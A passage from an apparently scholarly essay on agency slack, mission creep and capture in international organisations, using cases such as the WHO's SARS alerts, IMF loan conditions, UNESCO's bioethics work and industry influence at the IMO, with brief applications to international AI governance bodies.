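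Agents can also open themselves to outside allies, which Hawkins and Jacoby (2007) call permeability in *Agent permeability, principal delegation and the European Court of Human Rights*. Permeability depends on how many kinds of outsider can take part, how close they get to the important decisions, and how much they can see of how the agent decides. Outsiders give the agent information it would otherwise have to get from its principals, and arguments to justify its actions. They can also change what the agent believes. States delegated to the European Court of Human Rights slowly and in stages because they worried about its independence. The court's conduct over its first two decades reassured them, while its growing permeability in time gave it more autonomy. Hawkins and Jacoby add that extreme permeability may reduce an agent's autonomy, because the outsiders start to control it.

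An agent can also shield its work by complying only in form. The manager might send the owners a completed inspection form every month without doing the inspection. Heldt and colleagues credit Hawkins and Jacoby with the idea that agents build "dualist" structures, which keep unwanted behaviour out of the principals' sight. A testing institute could similarly publish every report its government requires, in the required format, without recording why it chose easy tests over hard ones.

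Shielding is probably the most harmful of these strategies because principals can't object to something they never see. The WTO's members, by contrast, could read the Appellate Body's rulings and protest.

### The World Health Organization and SARS

In 2003 the World Health Organization's (WHO) regulations required governments to report outbreaks of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. According to Cortell and Peterson, the WHO had no legal authority to publish outbreak information from any source other than these reports. It had done so once anyway, in 1970, when Guinea ignored repeated appeals to report a cholera outbreak and the director-general, Marcolino Candau, announced it himself. He admitted that he was acting outside the regulations, but argued that the WHO's constitution required him to act.

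WHO staff began asking for wider powers in 1995. In 1997, before the member states had granted them, the WHO started using a network that searched non-governmental sources for signs of outbreaks, including outbreaks of diseases that the regulations didn't cover. The member states approved this in 2001. By then the WHO depended less on governments for information, much as Hawkins and Jacoby's argument would predict.

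In February 2003 the WHO learned of SARS, a new and sometimes fatal respiratory disease. Its officials publicly accused China of keeping WHO staff out of Guangdong province, where they thought the outbreak might have begun. On 12 March the WHO issued a global alert. In March and April it warned travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto, Taiwan and parts of China, and set conditions for lifting the warnings. It did this without the consent of the governments affected, and China and Canada complained. Some WHO staff had opposed the warnings because they feared that a mistake would damage the organization's reputation. David Fidler, a legal scholar whom Cortell and Peterson cite, notes that the warnings went beyond even the new powers the WHO was then proposing for itself.

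Lindemann uses the SARS alerts in *When Do International Organisations Slack?* to illustrate the claim that bodies slack more under policy entrepreneurs, leaders who bring a political agenda to the job and have the standing to pursue it. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO's director-general at the time of the 2003 alerts, fits this description fairly well, as she was a former prime minister of Norway.

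The WHO knew that the affected governments would object, and it could have waited for the May meeting of the World Health Assembly, where all its members vote. It is much less clear what the members as a group wanted in March. The regulations didn't mention SARS, but its constitution required the WHO to provide "information, counsel and assistance in the field of health". The known complaints came from a few of the 192 member governments.

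In late May the Assembly unanimously asked the director-general to use unofficial reports and to alert the world to serious threats "after informing the government concerned". In 2005 it adopted new International Health Regulations, which cover any disease that could become an international emergency. They let the director-general declare such an emergency and issue temporary recommendations on travel and trade after consulting an expert committee, even if the affected state disagrees.

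The WHO's members approved afterwards, but there may still have been slack. There was none only if they would have approved beforehand had anyone asked. They may instead have changed their minds since, or they may still dislike what happened and see no point in fighting over it.

In the resolution, the members approved a policy for future outbreaks without knowing how those would end, and China and Canada did not vote against it. This is slight evidence that the two countries accepted the policy as well as its result, whereas a vote of thanks would mostly have reflected that the outbreak was ending well. However, they voted after SARS had shown them how dangerous a hidden outbreak could be, so the vote can't settle what they wanted in March.

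The WHO appears to have exceeded its mandate and defied some of its members, but there is little evidence that it acted against the wishes of its members as a group. Cortell and Peterson class the case as slippage, which by their own condition must run against what the members intend. Yet they also conclude that states saw the WHO's actions as a desirable protection, which is hard to reconcile with that condition.

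Whether the WHO's conduct in March counts as agency slack shouldn't depend on how severe SARS turned out to be. If the disease had been mild and the warnings had emptied Toronto's hotels unnecessarily, the Assembly might well have punished the WHO for the same conduct. *State Support* suggests that some scholars' view of the episode as a sign that states were losing control of global health "may be 'greatly exaggerated'", and states did write the new powers themselves.

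### Staffing, voting rules and the UN evidence

The WHO and the WTO slacked, if at all, only in particular areas of their work. Cortell and Peterson explain this by whether staff have their own view of what the body should do and whether they can act on it. Career professionals with a shared training, such as doctors or trade lawyers, are more likely to develop such a view than officials on loan from governments. Staff have the most room to act on it when they don't need permission first and only a broad agreement among states could stop or reverse them.

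WHO staff needed a two-thirds majority of the members for the budget and for new codes and treaties, so they had to persuade governments. In 1981, for example, they won a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes despite opposition from the Reagan administration. They could publish information about diseases without a vote, and no coalition of states could alter their expert reports. At the WTO, the secretariat of about 550 people had little power to decide anything, but the Appellate Body's rulings stood unless every member agreed to reject them.

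Opportunity alone doesn't produce slack. Cortell and Peterson (2006), in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, describe the SARS warnings and the WTO rulings as exceptions, and find that even agents capable of slack usually do what their principals intend. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control-less agency slack?*, argue that agents vary too much for tighter control to always mean less slack.

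Heldt and colleagues looked for patterns of slack across 16 UN institutions, using management reports by the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent UN oversight body. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganisation, which made 17 cases. Since slack is hard to see directly, they inferred it from four reactions by member states: hiring someone to evaluate the institution, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget, or cutting its staff. They counted an institution as slacking if they found at least two of these reactions, or one that the inspectors stressed heavily.

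They then tested four conditions: whether the secretariat controls hiring and promotion, whether outside groups have wide access, whether authority is spread across many units so that the leadership can shift blame onto them, and whether the mandate is vague. They used qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that consistently occur with an outcome, instead of estimating the average effect of each condition.

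Slack was associated with two combinations of features, both including secretariat control of staffing. The first also had wide outside access, as at the International Labour Organization, the Universal Postal Union and the WHO. The second also had dispersed authority and a vague mandate, as at the World Intellectual Property Organization. UNESCO fitted both. Together, the two combinations covered nine of the 11 cases of slack.

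Simple counts from the published scores, treating any score above 0.5 as a yes, show how much of this comes from staffing.

| Condition | Cases of slack where it was present | Cases of slack where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat controls staffing | 10 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Wide outside access | 8 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Dispersed authority | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Vague mandate | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

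A vague mandate alone made almost no difference to agency slack, which is surprising given how much effort states put into drafting mandates. But the numbers are small, and coding a couple of cases differently would change them.

The Food and Agriculture Organization was the only institution that controlled its own staffing but showed little slack. Heldt and colleagues note that it issued 6,477 short-term contracts in a single year, almost twice the number of its regular staff, and they suspect that people who leave so soon don't absorb a secretariat's outlook. It also had a precise mandate, little outside access and centralised authority. Donor states had a strong hold over staffing at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime because they paid for particular posts and projects, but the office still showed slack. Only some of its members had this hold, and an unfinished merger of two older bodies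 had left it with duplicate structures that made blame easy to shift.

Inferring slack from states' reactions misses slack that nobody punished and picks up budget cuts that states made for other reasons, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. It would not count the SARS warnings, because the Assembly rewarded them. The staffing result may have a deeper problem. States that can't choose a body's staff have to control it in some other way, so they might use committees and outside evaluators more often where the secretariat does the hiring, even if it behaves well. The study supports a link between staffing and conflict with member states, but it is weaker evidence that staffing causes slack.

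### Bureaucracies with authority of their own

Barnett and Finnemore think principal-agent analysis has trouble explaining why an international body would want anything its members don't. A lawyer has a career and interests before any client hires her, but states create an international secretariat and write its mission, so it isn't obvious where separate interests would come from. One older answer, from the economist William Niskanen, is that bureaucrats want bigger budgets and a wider remit. But Barnett and Finnemore observe that many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations.

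Their own answer draws on the sociologist Max Weber. People tend to obey bureaucracies because they regard impersonal rules as legitimate and because the staff know things that others don't. This gives an international body some authority that does not come from states. Its staff use this authority when they classify people and things. Officials at the UN refugee agency, for example, help decide who counts as a refugee. Barnett and Finnemore report that these officials came to see refugees as powerless by definition, and so felt no need to consult them about decisions such as when to send them home.

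The same features can make a body behave oddly without anybody disobeying. Staff follow routines because routines make their work predictable, and over time they may forget what the routines were for. Specialists see the part of a problem that their training covers. A testing institute might keep running a safety test that every new AI model passes, because its procedures require the test and its staff are good at it. The governments paying for this would get poor value, but the staff would be working hard and following instructions. This would count as slack only if the staff knew that the governments wanted something else.

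Threatening to cut the body's budget may work on staff who are pursuing their own aims. It is unlikely to help with staff who believe they are following the rules, since they may respond by following them more closely. In that case, states would do better to change the body's routines or hire people with different training.

The principal-agent framework, as Hawkins and colleagues set it out, leaves agents' preferences open, so a theorist can fill them in with professional norms as easily as with greed. Cortell and Peterson, for example, use a body's culture to explain what its staff want and its rules to explain what they can get away with. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory assumes selfish bureaucrats. But because the framework allows any preferences, it can't predict slack until someone has studied the body's staff.

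The reply also does not address the difficulty of identifying slack. An observer has to know what the principals wanted, but Barnett and Finnemore argue that international bodies help shape how states understand a problem. If a group of testing institutes defines what counts as a dangerous capability and ministries adopt its definition, the ministries will be judging the institutes by the institutes' own standard.

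## Mission creep: when the work outgrows the mandate

Mission creep occurs when an agent's tasks grow beyond its mandate without a decision by its principals. In a small example, the WHO began using unofficial sources on outbreaks, and its members approved the practice only later. Mission creep is not always agency slack, because the principals may welcome the extra work.

Critics of international bodies often use "mission creep" more loosely. Babb and Buira (2004), in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*, describe it as a systematic shift of activities away from original mandates. This definition leaves out who decided on the shift, so it would include a body whose members had voted for every new task.

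### What only looks like mission creep

Suppose the manager of the block of flats now spends his Fridays on the garden. If the owners voted for this at an annual meeting, they expanded his job. If his contract covers "the building and its grounds", the garden was always part of his job. Anyone can check both by reading the minutes and the contract. Lawyers may disagree about what "grounds" includes, but they are interpreting the same text.

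Adaptation to a changed problem is harder to recognise. Suppose the contract tells the manager to keep the stairwell free of fire hazards. Residents start charging electric bicycles in their flats, and he starts going in to inspect the batteries. No vote or clause allows this, but he says the job is the same and the hazard has moved. To judge that claim, we would need to know what the owners would have wanted if they had thought of batteries when they wrote the contract, and the contract doesn't tell us because they hadn't. A later vote doesn't settle the question either, as the SARS case showed.

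### Vague charters and shrinking work

Charters often list broad aims next to a few specific powers, because states find it easier to agree on aims. Staff can cite an aim to justify a task that the charter does not specify. After some years the task is routine, and a state that dislikes it has to overturn an established practice, which is harder than refusing a proposal.

Mission creep happened at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Its 1944 charter named high employment and real income among its purposes, but had no provision for attaching conditions to loans. Babb and Buira traced the conditions through borrowers' agreements with the Fund. Peru's first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and set no explicit targets. Its 1963 agreement had six pages and included fiscal and monetary targets, and its 1993 agreement had thirteen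 and covered privatisation and labour law. The IMF's members gave conditions a legal basis only in 1969, more than a decade after the practice began.

In the 1980s the IMF began to require "structural" reforms such as privatisation, citing its aim of promoting growth. The average number of formal structural conditions per programme rose from 2 in 1987 to 16 in 1997. Joseph Gold, who had long run the IMF's legal department, thought this confused a purpose with a power. He wrote that the purpose could "in neither logic nor law" become jurisdiction over economic growth.

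A body may also look for new work because its old work is disappearing. It still has staff and offices, so it offers something else that clients or funders value, and the new clients then have a reason to defend it. The IMF oversaw a system of fixed exchange rates until that system collapsed in the early 1970s. Many developing countries could now borrow from private banks, and the number of IMF programmes fell sharply. Babb and Buira describe the IMF as so "desperate for customers" that it softened some of its conditions. By the end of the decade it routinely required borrowers to keep up payments to their private creditors, and it later worked closely with the banks.

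IMF members may well have wanted the organisation to deal with a new problem, the debt crisis of 1982, when governments across the developing world were close to default. This explanation fits the numbers at least as well as a search for relevance does, although the timing is consistent with both. Of the IMF's agreements with six Latin American and Caribbean countries, fewer than 20% made keeping up with foreign payments a formal condition in 1972–81, compared with nearly 80% in 1982–96.

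### Experts who define new problems

Specialists can see problems that governments have missed, and they often propose solutions that need more specialists. The best-documented case is UNESCO's move into bioethics, the study of moral questions raised by medicine and the life sciences. The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet says in the Graduate Institute's *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020) that no UN agency had a mandate in the field.

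Littoz-Monnet's *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics* traces how UNESCO expanded into bioethics. Federico Mayor, its director-general and a biochemist, worried that companies would turn the human genome into a commodity. UNESCO's constitution mentions human rights, so officials presented bioethics as a human rights question. In 1993 UNESCO set up a committee of 36 experts to work out how to draft an international text. Governments nominated candidates, but the director-general chose the members and prepared the agenda with the committee's leadership. Several members had won Nobel prizes, and very few were ethicists.

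The committee's draft became a universal declaration on the human genome in 1997, and two more declarations followed in 2003 and 2005. UNESCO also began helping governments set up national bioethics committees. It had helped create fourteen by the time of Littoz-Monnet's study, giving the secretariat a clientele that would use its texts and support its work. Meanwhile, the WHO opened its own ethics department, and the two organisations competed for control of the subject.

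Littoz-Monnet attributes the success to three tactics: officials acted as though the new work followed obviously from the old, made moral choices look technical, and borrowed authority from eminent experts. In *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* (2017), she concludes more broadly that a secretariat can expand into subjects where it has neither a mandate nor expertise, because it can bring in the expertise from outside.

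That would worry a government that relies on a narrow mandate to control an agent. However, the declarations were non-binding and member states adopted all three, so the later work rested on texts they had approved. UNESCO (2017), in an evaluation of its ethics programme, describes the organisation as a leader in the field since the 1990s. The case for mission creep is strongest in the first few years, when officials were creating demand for a text that, by Littoz-Monnet's account, few governments had wanted. Even then, Mayor may have been right about the genome, and a request from experts for a committee does not show whether they have found a real problem or want more work.

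### Tasks added one at a time

States can overload a body even if its staff never seek more work. Each government or donor asks for one addition, which is sensible by itself and requires few resources, and nobody has to decide whether the body can do all of its tasks. The people who benefit from each task then resist its removal.

In *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001), Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the bank, described how its work expanded. The bank began with postwar reconstruction, then lent for roads, ports and power plants. In 1973 its president, Robert McNamara, committed it to fighting rural poverty. It added economic reform programmes in the 1980s, and later work on the environment, corruption, Balkan reconstruction and AIDS. The governments that own the bank asked for some of this, often under pressure from campaigners. The bank's economists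 also made the expansion easier by treating social goals as means to growth. For example, they argued for girls' education in Pakistan by pointing to its economic returns, which kept the bank out of an argument about religion and women's rights.

Many of these additions aren't mission creep in the strict sense, because the bank's owners wanted them. But the owners apparently never chose the total that the additions produced. Einhorn thought it had grown beyond what any institution could manage, and the problem continued after her article appeared. *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames mission creep at all international institutions partly on changing shareholder priorities.

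Sometimes one member government drives most of the expansion. Babb and Buira conclude that the IMF's structural conditions owed more to the US Treasury than to the IMF's own bureaucracy, and call this "mission push". The conditions peaked during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, at 94 for South Korea and 140 for Indonesia. Stricter control of IMF staff would have done little to limit them, because the pressure came from the IMF's most powerful member.

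### When existing staff design the new body

Einhorn wanted the bank to hand some tasks to more specialised organisations. The staff of existing organisations often design such bodies, so a secretariat that can't expand its own mandate may still be able to help write another body's.

In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson measured how often existing international staff help design new organisations. Its opening chapter, *The Making of Global Governance*, describes a random sample of 180 organisations from a standard yearbook. For each one, Johnson recorded the staff's role in the design, which ranged from none, through supplying information or drafting proposals, to creating most of it themselves. Staff took some part in 65% of cases. States designed the sampled organisations alone before 1945, but existing staff helped design about 40% of those founded in 1945–49 and between 55%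 and 80% in each later period.

These shares include cases where a secretariat only supplied information, so they don't mean that secretariats designed two-thirds of the world's international bodies. To find out whether their involvement mattered, Johnson looked at four means of state control: money, oversight meetings, vetoes, and whether only government officials sit as delegates. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby, 2015) reports one of her estimates, that when staff design a body with little or no input from states, the chance that states hold oversight meetings at least once a year falls by 46 percentage points. States that care little about a subject might both leave the design to others and meet less often, which would produce the same pattern. Johnson used statistical controls and matched similar cases to deal with this, but these methods can't rule it out completely.

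Her case studies show staff getting results that states had resisted. In 1985, officials at the UN's environment programme wanted an international body on climate change, but the United States and many other governments opposed it. The officials and the World Meteorological Organization set up a small advisory group without the governments. The Reagan administration could no longer confine the issue to domestic policy, so it preferred to help create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments would have more say.

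States started the reform of the UN's work on AIDS. Six UN agencies were running separate AIDS programmes by the early 1990s, and the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands demanded a single body. They needed the agencies' knowledge and cooperation, so they let the agencies lead the design of UNAIDS. Busby notes that the agencies brought AIDS activists onto the UNAIDS board, which made it harder for states to impose decisions. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2014) finds that officials can gain freedom in designing a new organization even when they openly oppose what states want. This runs against the usual expectation that principals give less discretion to agents who disagree with them.

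Busby doubts that states are losing control in general. They can cut a body's funds, take the work elsewhere or replace its leaders. After audits in 2011 found that recipients had diverted some money from the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, its board forced a new general manager on the executive director, who resigned. Johnson also expects staff to have less influence over security matters, or when a capable and united group of states negotiates. A body to verify limits on frontier AI would touch on security, so governments would probably keep close control over its design. But if they lacked the technical knowledge to write the rules, they would still have to let others help.

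### Competition for AI work at the UN

Several UN bodies already have mandates that touch on AI. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026 that these mandates often clash, and that shrinking donor contributions worsen the rivalry. He describes UN bodies fighting over mandates, lobbying governments to strengthen one body at another's expense, and basing their advice on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore tried to limit the UN's role in the UN AI Panel to administrative support. Oweke took part in the negotiations, so he is well informed but not neutral, and he names no particular body or incident.

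The UN's own account is milder and covers all its work, not just AI. *A mandate for change* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the Secretary-General's review of mandates found several UN entities citing the same mandates to justify separate programmes and budgets. At a briefing in 2026, a United Nations speaker said that these shared citations showed overlap was at least possible, and that the 2027 budget would begin to assign tasks according to what each body does best. Two departments can cite the same resolution in good faith, so this supports Oweke's claim of duplication better than his claim of lobbying. casquebleu's newsletter *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* denies that mandates cause the duplication at all. Oweke's emphasis on money also suggests this, since bodies short of funds would probably compete however carefully states worded their mandates.

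The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is the clearest example of growing AI work. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many uses. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that backers, led by a Chinese state-backed academy, are now turning the standard into a testing system. The ITU has also opened groups on embodied AI, such as robots, and on verifying the identity of AI agents.

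The ITU formally adopted the standard, so the standard itself doesn't look like mission creep. Running a testing system is a different job, and whether it counts as mission creep depends on whether the members decide on it or the charter already allows it. The backing from states and companies makes the case look more like the World Bank than like UNESCO. Some overlap with other testers might be useful, because governments could compare their results.

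### How broad a mandate should be

A narrow mandate can guard against mission creep, but it is risky for a technology that changes quickly. If states take two years to agree on a text and another year to hire staff, the new body starts work with a three-year-old description of AI. A mandate written for chatbots might not cover AI agents that move money or run laboratories. SARS exposed the same weakness in the WHO's short list of reportable diseases, and the WHO's member states then chose a much broader mandate.

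A mandate can be broad about the subject and narrow about powers. For example, it might let a body examine any AI system but give it no power beyond publishing its findings. This is better than listing the technologies the body may examine, but it may not prevent mission creep, since UNESCO built up its position in bioethics almost entirely through advice and non-binding texts.

States can also set a date for the mandate to end unless they renew it. Suppose the twelve owners need seven votes to start or stop any task. Five want the manager to go on gardening, five want him to stop, and two never vote. Neither side can reach seven, so he carries on indefinitely unless the task has an end date. Such dates are rare at the UN. The UN's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946 as sources of mandates, and Global Issues reports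 that over 85% of mandates have no provision for review or termination. The review proposed expiry clauses for new resolutions, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*. In March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 for a resolution on how states create, carry out and review mandates, according to Global Issues' *UN80* (2026).

Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects states to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the UN AI Panel, between October 2027 and August 2028. They could then renew, deepen or shut down the UN's AI work. A broad mandate seems reasonable for an advisory body that faces such a review, although its staff will have a strong reason to spend the preceding year pleasing governments. An expiry date is harder to justify for an inspectorate, because it would weaken the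 credibility that states created the inspectorate to provide.

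## Capture by powerful states, companies or experts

Capture occurs when one interested party has lasting control of an agent's output at the expense of the principals as a group. That party can be an outsider, such as a company, or one of the principals. The US Treasury's push for more conditions on IMF loans may be capture by a principal.

Suppose the manager of the block of flats gives every lift repair to the same firm. If he can't be bothered to collect other quotes, he is shirking. If he chooses the firm because one owner has shares in it and could get him dismissed, that owner has captured him. If the owners check his work, a lazy manager will probably improve, but a captured one may just get better at justifying his choice, because he still depends on the same owner.

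One party can also get its way without capture. An owner who wants a marble floor might win the vote by promising to support her neighbours' bicycle shed. That is open bargaining, and anyone who dislikes the deal can vote against it. Or the manager may give the lift firm all the work because it is the best firm in town, which is what his job requires.

An accusation of capture therefore needs evidence that the agent's output follows one party's interests even when the facts support a different conclusion, that this party has a channel of influence, and that the other principals are worse off as a result. Suppose the firm won all 12 repair jobs in ten years, eight of its quotes were higher than a rival's, and the lift broke down as often as the one next door. If the owners then discovered the shareholding, they would have a good case. The shareholding alone would show only that capture was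 possible. Channels of influence are the easiest of the three to observe, and accusations of capture often rest on little other evidence.

### Powerful states

The United States controls the IMF with only 17% of the votes, according to Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011). Stone attributes this to its outside options, because a state that can get what it wants by other means can't credibly promise to obey rules it dislikes when it cares strongly about the result. The formal rules apply in ordinary times, but the other members want such a state to stay, so they tolerate informal procedures that let it have its way when it cares that strongly. At the IMF, a weak executive board delegates much to a strong management, and the United States has a back channel to that management.

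Stone therefore predicts that the IMF will make exceptions to its rules when the United States pushes for them, but only for important countries that urgently need money. He tests this against the IMF's records of its loan conditions, including those it modified or waived. This is better than counting votes or meetings because it measures whether decisions follow American interests. But an impartial IMF might also bend its rules for a large country in crisis, because a default there would hurt everyone. Exceptions for small countries that matter to Washington for military or diplomatic reasons would be stronger evidence of capture.

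It is harder to say whether the other members lose. They are worse off than they would be if the IMF always followed its rules, and Stone thinks the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world by favouring American preferences. But if the IMF had never made exceptions, the United States might have stopped working through it. Stone points to the UN Security Council, which the United States marginalised when it failed to support American policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. On this account, the informal privileges keep the United States participating, which puts them somewhere between capture and bargaining. They seem closer to capture when the other members can't see how often the United States uses them.

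Something similar is likely in AI. The few countries that host frontier AI companies could manage fairly well without an international agency, so they would probably expect informal privileges in return for joining one.

Governments also lend staff to international bodies. An official who expects to return to her ministry in two years has good reason to keep it happy, and she can tell it things that other members don't hear. A body that is short of specialists may have to accept them from the few governments that can spare any. The risk depends on which posts they fill. Other members should worry more if officials from one country choose which AI models a testing agency tests than if they run its payroll.

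Donors can steer a body by earmarking their grants for particular uses. The WHO had revenue of $3.1 billion in 2025, and Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that 83% of it came from voluntary contributions. About $2.5 billion of these contributions supported the WHO's programme budget. Only 8% of that was fully flexible or tied to a broad theme, and donors had earmarked the rest. The position was similar in 2022–23, when the WHO counted 6.6% of its voluntary contributions as fully flexible.

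Subjects that donors overlook, such as noncommunicable diseases in Think Global Health's example, go short of money. In Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts*, the WHO's secretariat urges countries to focus on essential mandates and stop using earmarked funding to divert the organisation from them. No single donor controls the whole WHO, so earmarking there looks more like multiple principals each paying for their own programme than like capture of the organisation. A single programme is easier to capture because one donor may pay for nearly all of it.

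### Companies at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) regulates shipping for 174 member states. Industry associations attend its meetings as observers, but governments can put company employees on their delegations. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) found that 31% of the nations at an environment committee meeting had direct business interests in their delegations. Climate Home's *UN shipping climate talks ‘captured’ by industry* puts the count at 31 of 100 states.

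The shipping researchers Psaraftis and Kontovas, in *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, looked more closely at the committee's meeting of April 2018. Seven delegations they discuss had these industry members:

| Delegation | Delegates | Industry members named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 10 | 4 from the shipowners' union | 40% |
| Denmark | 24 | 4 from the shipping company Maersk, 2 from the shipowners' association | 25% |
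| Brazil | 21 | 5 from the mining company Vale | 24% |
| Norway | 17 | 4 from DNV GL | 24% |
| South Korea | 24 | 5 from the Korean Register | 21% |
| Germany | 20 | 4 from DNV GL | 20% |
| Japan | 45 | 7 from the shipowners' association | 16% |

DNV GL and the Korean Register are classification societies, companies that check whether ships meet technical standards. At least 35 of the seven delegations' 161 members (22%) came from industry. Psaraftis and Kontovas chose these delegations as illustrations, so the average industry share for all states may be lower. Shipowners' associations sent another 47 people as observers.

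A government can let its industry advisers speak for it, so one company may speak through several delegations at the same meeting. At one meeting, the classification society DNV GL had ten people, spread across the delegations of Germany, Norway and the classification societies' own association. Participant lists can also hide who employs someone. An employee of Lloyd's Register, another classification society, appeared on that meeting's list only as a manager at an association of marine professionals.

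Companies also supply much of the information. A serious proposal to the IMO may require technical studies, which many governments can't easily afford. Psaraftis and Kontovas counted 10,146 submissions since 2010, and the classification societies' association ranked fourth, behind the United States, Japan and Germany.

Companies can also influence regulators through their past and future jobs. A regulator who hopes to work for a shipping line may not want to annoy it, and one who came from the industry may still see its problems as former colleagues do. Counts of delegates miss both effects because they record only current employers.

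All this is good evidence that shipping companies had channels of influence, but it is much less clear that they controlled the results. InfluenceMap reports that three large shipping associations lobbied to delay any climate rules until 2023, and even then would support only voluntary ones. At the April 2018 meeting, states adopted a target of cutting shipping's total emissions by at least half by 2050. They left the final strategy until 2023, which fits the associations' wishes, but the target doesn't obviously fit them. Seven years earlier, the strongest resistance to the first mandatory efficiency rules had come from governments, including those of China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

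Drawing partly on their own experience of the meetings, Psaraftis and Kontovas found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow the process, and they blame the slow pace on the number of parties with some influence. They also think InfluenceMap's scoring was too simple, because it marked countries and companies down for opposing a measure even when they had valid technical or safety concerns. Prehn (2025), who observed the IMO's decision-making closely, describes how it can reach results that match no delegation's preferences.

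Recent events also count against the idea that industry simply controls the outcome. In October 2025 the committee postponed by a year its decision on a set of emissions rules. MarineLink's *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds* quotes the head of the International Chamber of Shipping, one of the three associations that InfluenceMap had accused, expressing disappointment, and reports a complaint that delegates were intimidated. In BIMCO's *Industry united in support of IMO as its global regulator* (2026), seven shipping associations stressed that it was important for states to agree on a way forward. The associations may have changed their minds since 2017, or found it easy to support rules that were already in trouble, but they did not get the agreement they asked for.

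Much of what critics call capture of the IMO happens one step up the chain of delegation, among the member states that make its rules. If Vale persuades Brazil, it has captured the Brazilian government's delegation, and the IMO's secretariat may serve its members faithfully and still be unable to do anything about it. Kitack Lim, then the IMO's secretary-general, replied to InfluenceMap's report that the make-up of delegations was "entirely a matter for the countries themselves", as Ships & Ports reported. That correctly describes the rules, but it doesn't help a country whose citizens want something different from its shipowners.

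### Expert communities

Experts can capture a body without offering it anything, because they already do its work. If a building's residents ask five lift engineers how to make it safer, they will probably hear a lot about the lift, even if the fire doors are in a worse state. The engineers may be entirely right about the lift. The residents lose out because nobody asked about the fire doors, and that leaves no wrong answer for anyone to correct.

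Experts can also capture a scientific panel when its members have the same training. They agree quickly on what counts as good evidence, and they recommend people whose work they know for vacancies. In AI, testing specialists might concentrate on what a single model does in a laboratory, since that is what they can measure, and leave out what happens when millions of people rely on the same model. Whoever picks the members therefore has some power over which questions come up. UNESCO's bioethics committee, for example, had very few ethicists.

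Capture by experts is hard to distinguish from experts being right, because they may agree when the evidence is strong. A useful check is to give the same data to people with different training and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Another is to collect questions from governments and other disciplines before the panel meets, then look at which ones the panel dropped and why.

Experts with a cause use the same routes as companies. Psaraftis and Kontovas found 29 people at the 2018 meeting under the name of the Clean Shipping Coalition, an umbrella group for environmental campaigners, including five from University College London and one from InfluenceMap. The association of marine professionals regularly lists other University College London staff as its own members, without naming the university.

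### Whether independence from states improves performance

More independent international bodies should perform better if states often capture such bodies, but worse if agency slack is the bigger problem. Lall tested this on 53 organisations in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). He measured performance using ratings by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. Most of the ratings covered results, costs and management.

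Lall measured each organisation's independence with six items. Three are whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. The others are whether that body decides by majority vote, how much of the organisation's contributions come from non-state donors, and how much income the organisation earns itself. He scored each organisation once on its formal rules and once on what happens in practice, using financial statements and a survey of the organisations' heads.

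Scores for formal independence and independence in practice were only modestly correlated (r = 0.35). Independence in practice predicted better performance in five of six statistical models, while formal independence did so in none. When Lall averaged the performance ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, an extra point of independence in practice went with a rating about 0.11 higher. The difference for an extra point of formal independence was 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance.

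Lall compares two UN food agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme. Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general drafts the budget and proposes policies, and members can decide most matters by majority. In practice, committees of state delegates make the proposals, and members almost always wait for consensus. In 1954, Western food exporters protected their own sales by securing FAO guidelines that stopped food aid from displacing imports. The World Food Programme has similar formal rules, but its staff do write its plans. During the Cold War, they pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. The donor ratings put the World Food Programme near the top and the FAO near the bottom. Heldt and colleagues found little slack at the FAO, which fits this account, since a body can obey its members closely and still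 do poor work.

States may also give more freedom to bodies that already perform well. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, allowed for this in a study of 54 institutions. He estimated the effect in each direction, using only the part of an institution's independence that other factors predict, such as its tasks and its partnerships. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in independence still improved performance enough to move an institution from the middle of the ranking to about the 86th percentile. The effect of performance on independence was less consistent. The method assumes that tasks and partnerships affect performance only through independence. This is doubtful, because a good partner can also improve performance directly, but Lall got similar results when he left the partnerships out.

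In a statement published by the University of Oxford, Lall concludes that institutions can be effective only if powerful members are kept from "capturing" them. His evidence supports a narrower claim about capture by states. It provides little reassurance about capture by companies, because two of the six items he uses to measure independence count non-government funding as independence, and a body funded by company donations would score well on them. The performance ratings also come from rich donor governments, although Lall found that they agree fairly well with surveys that include developing countries.

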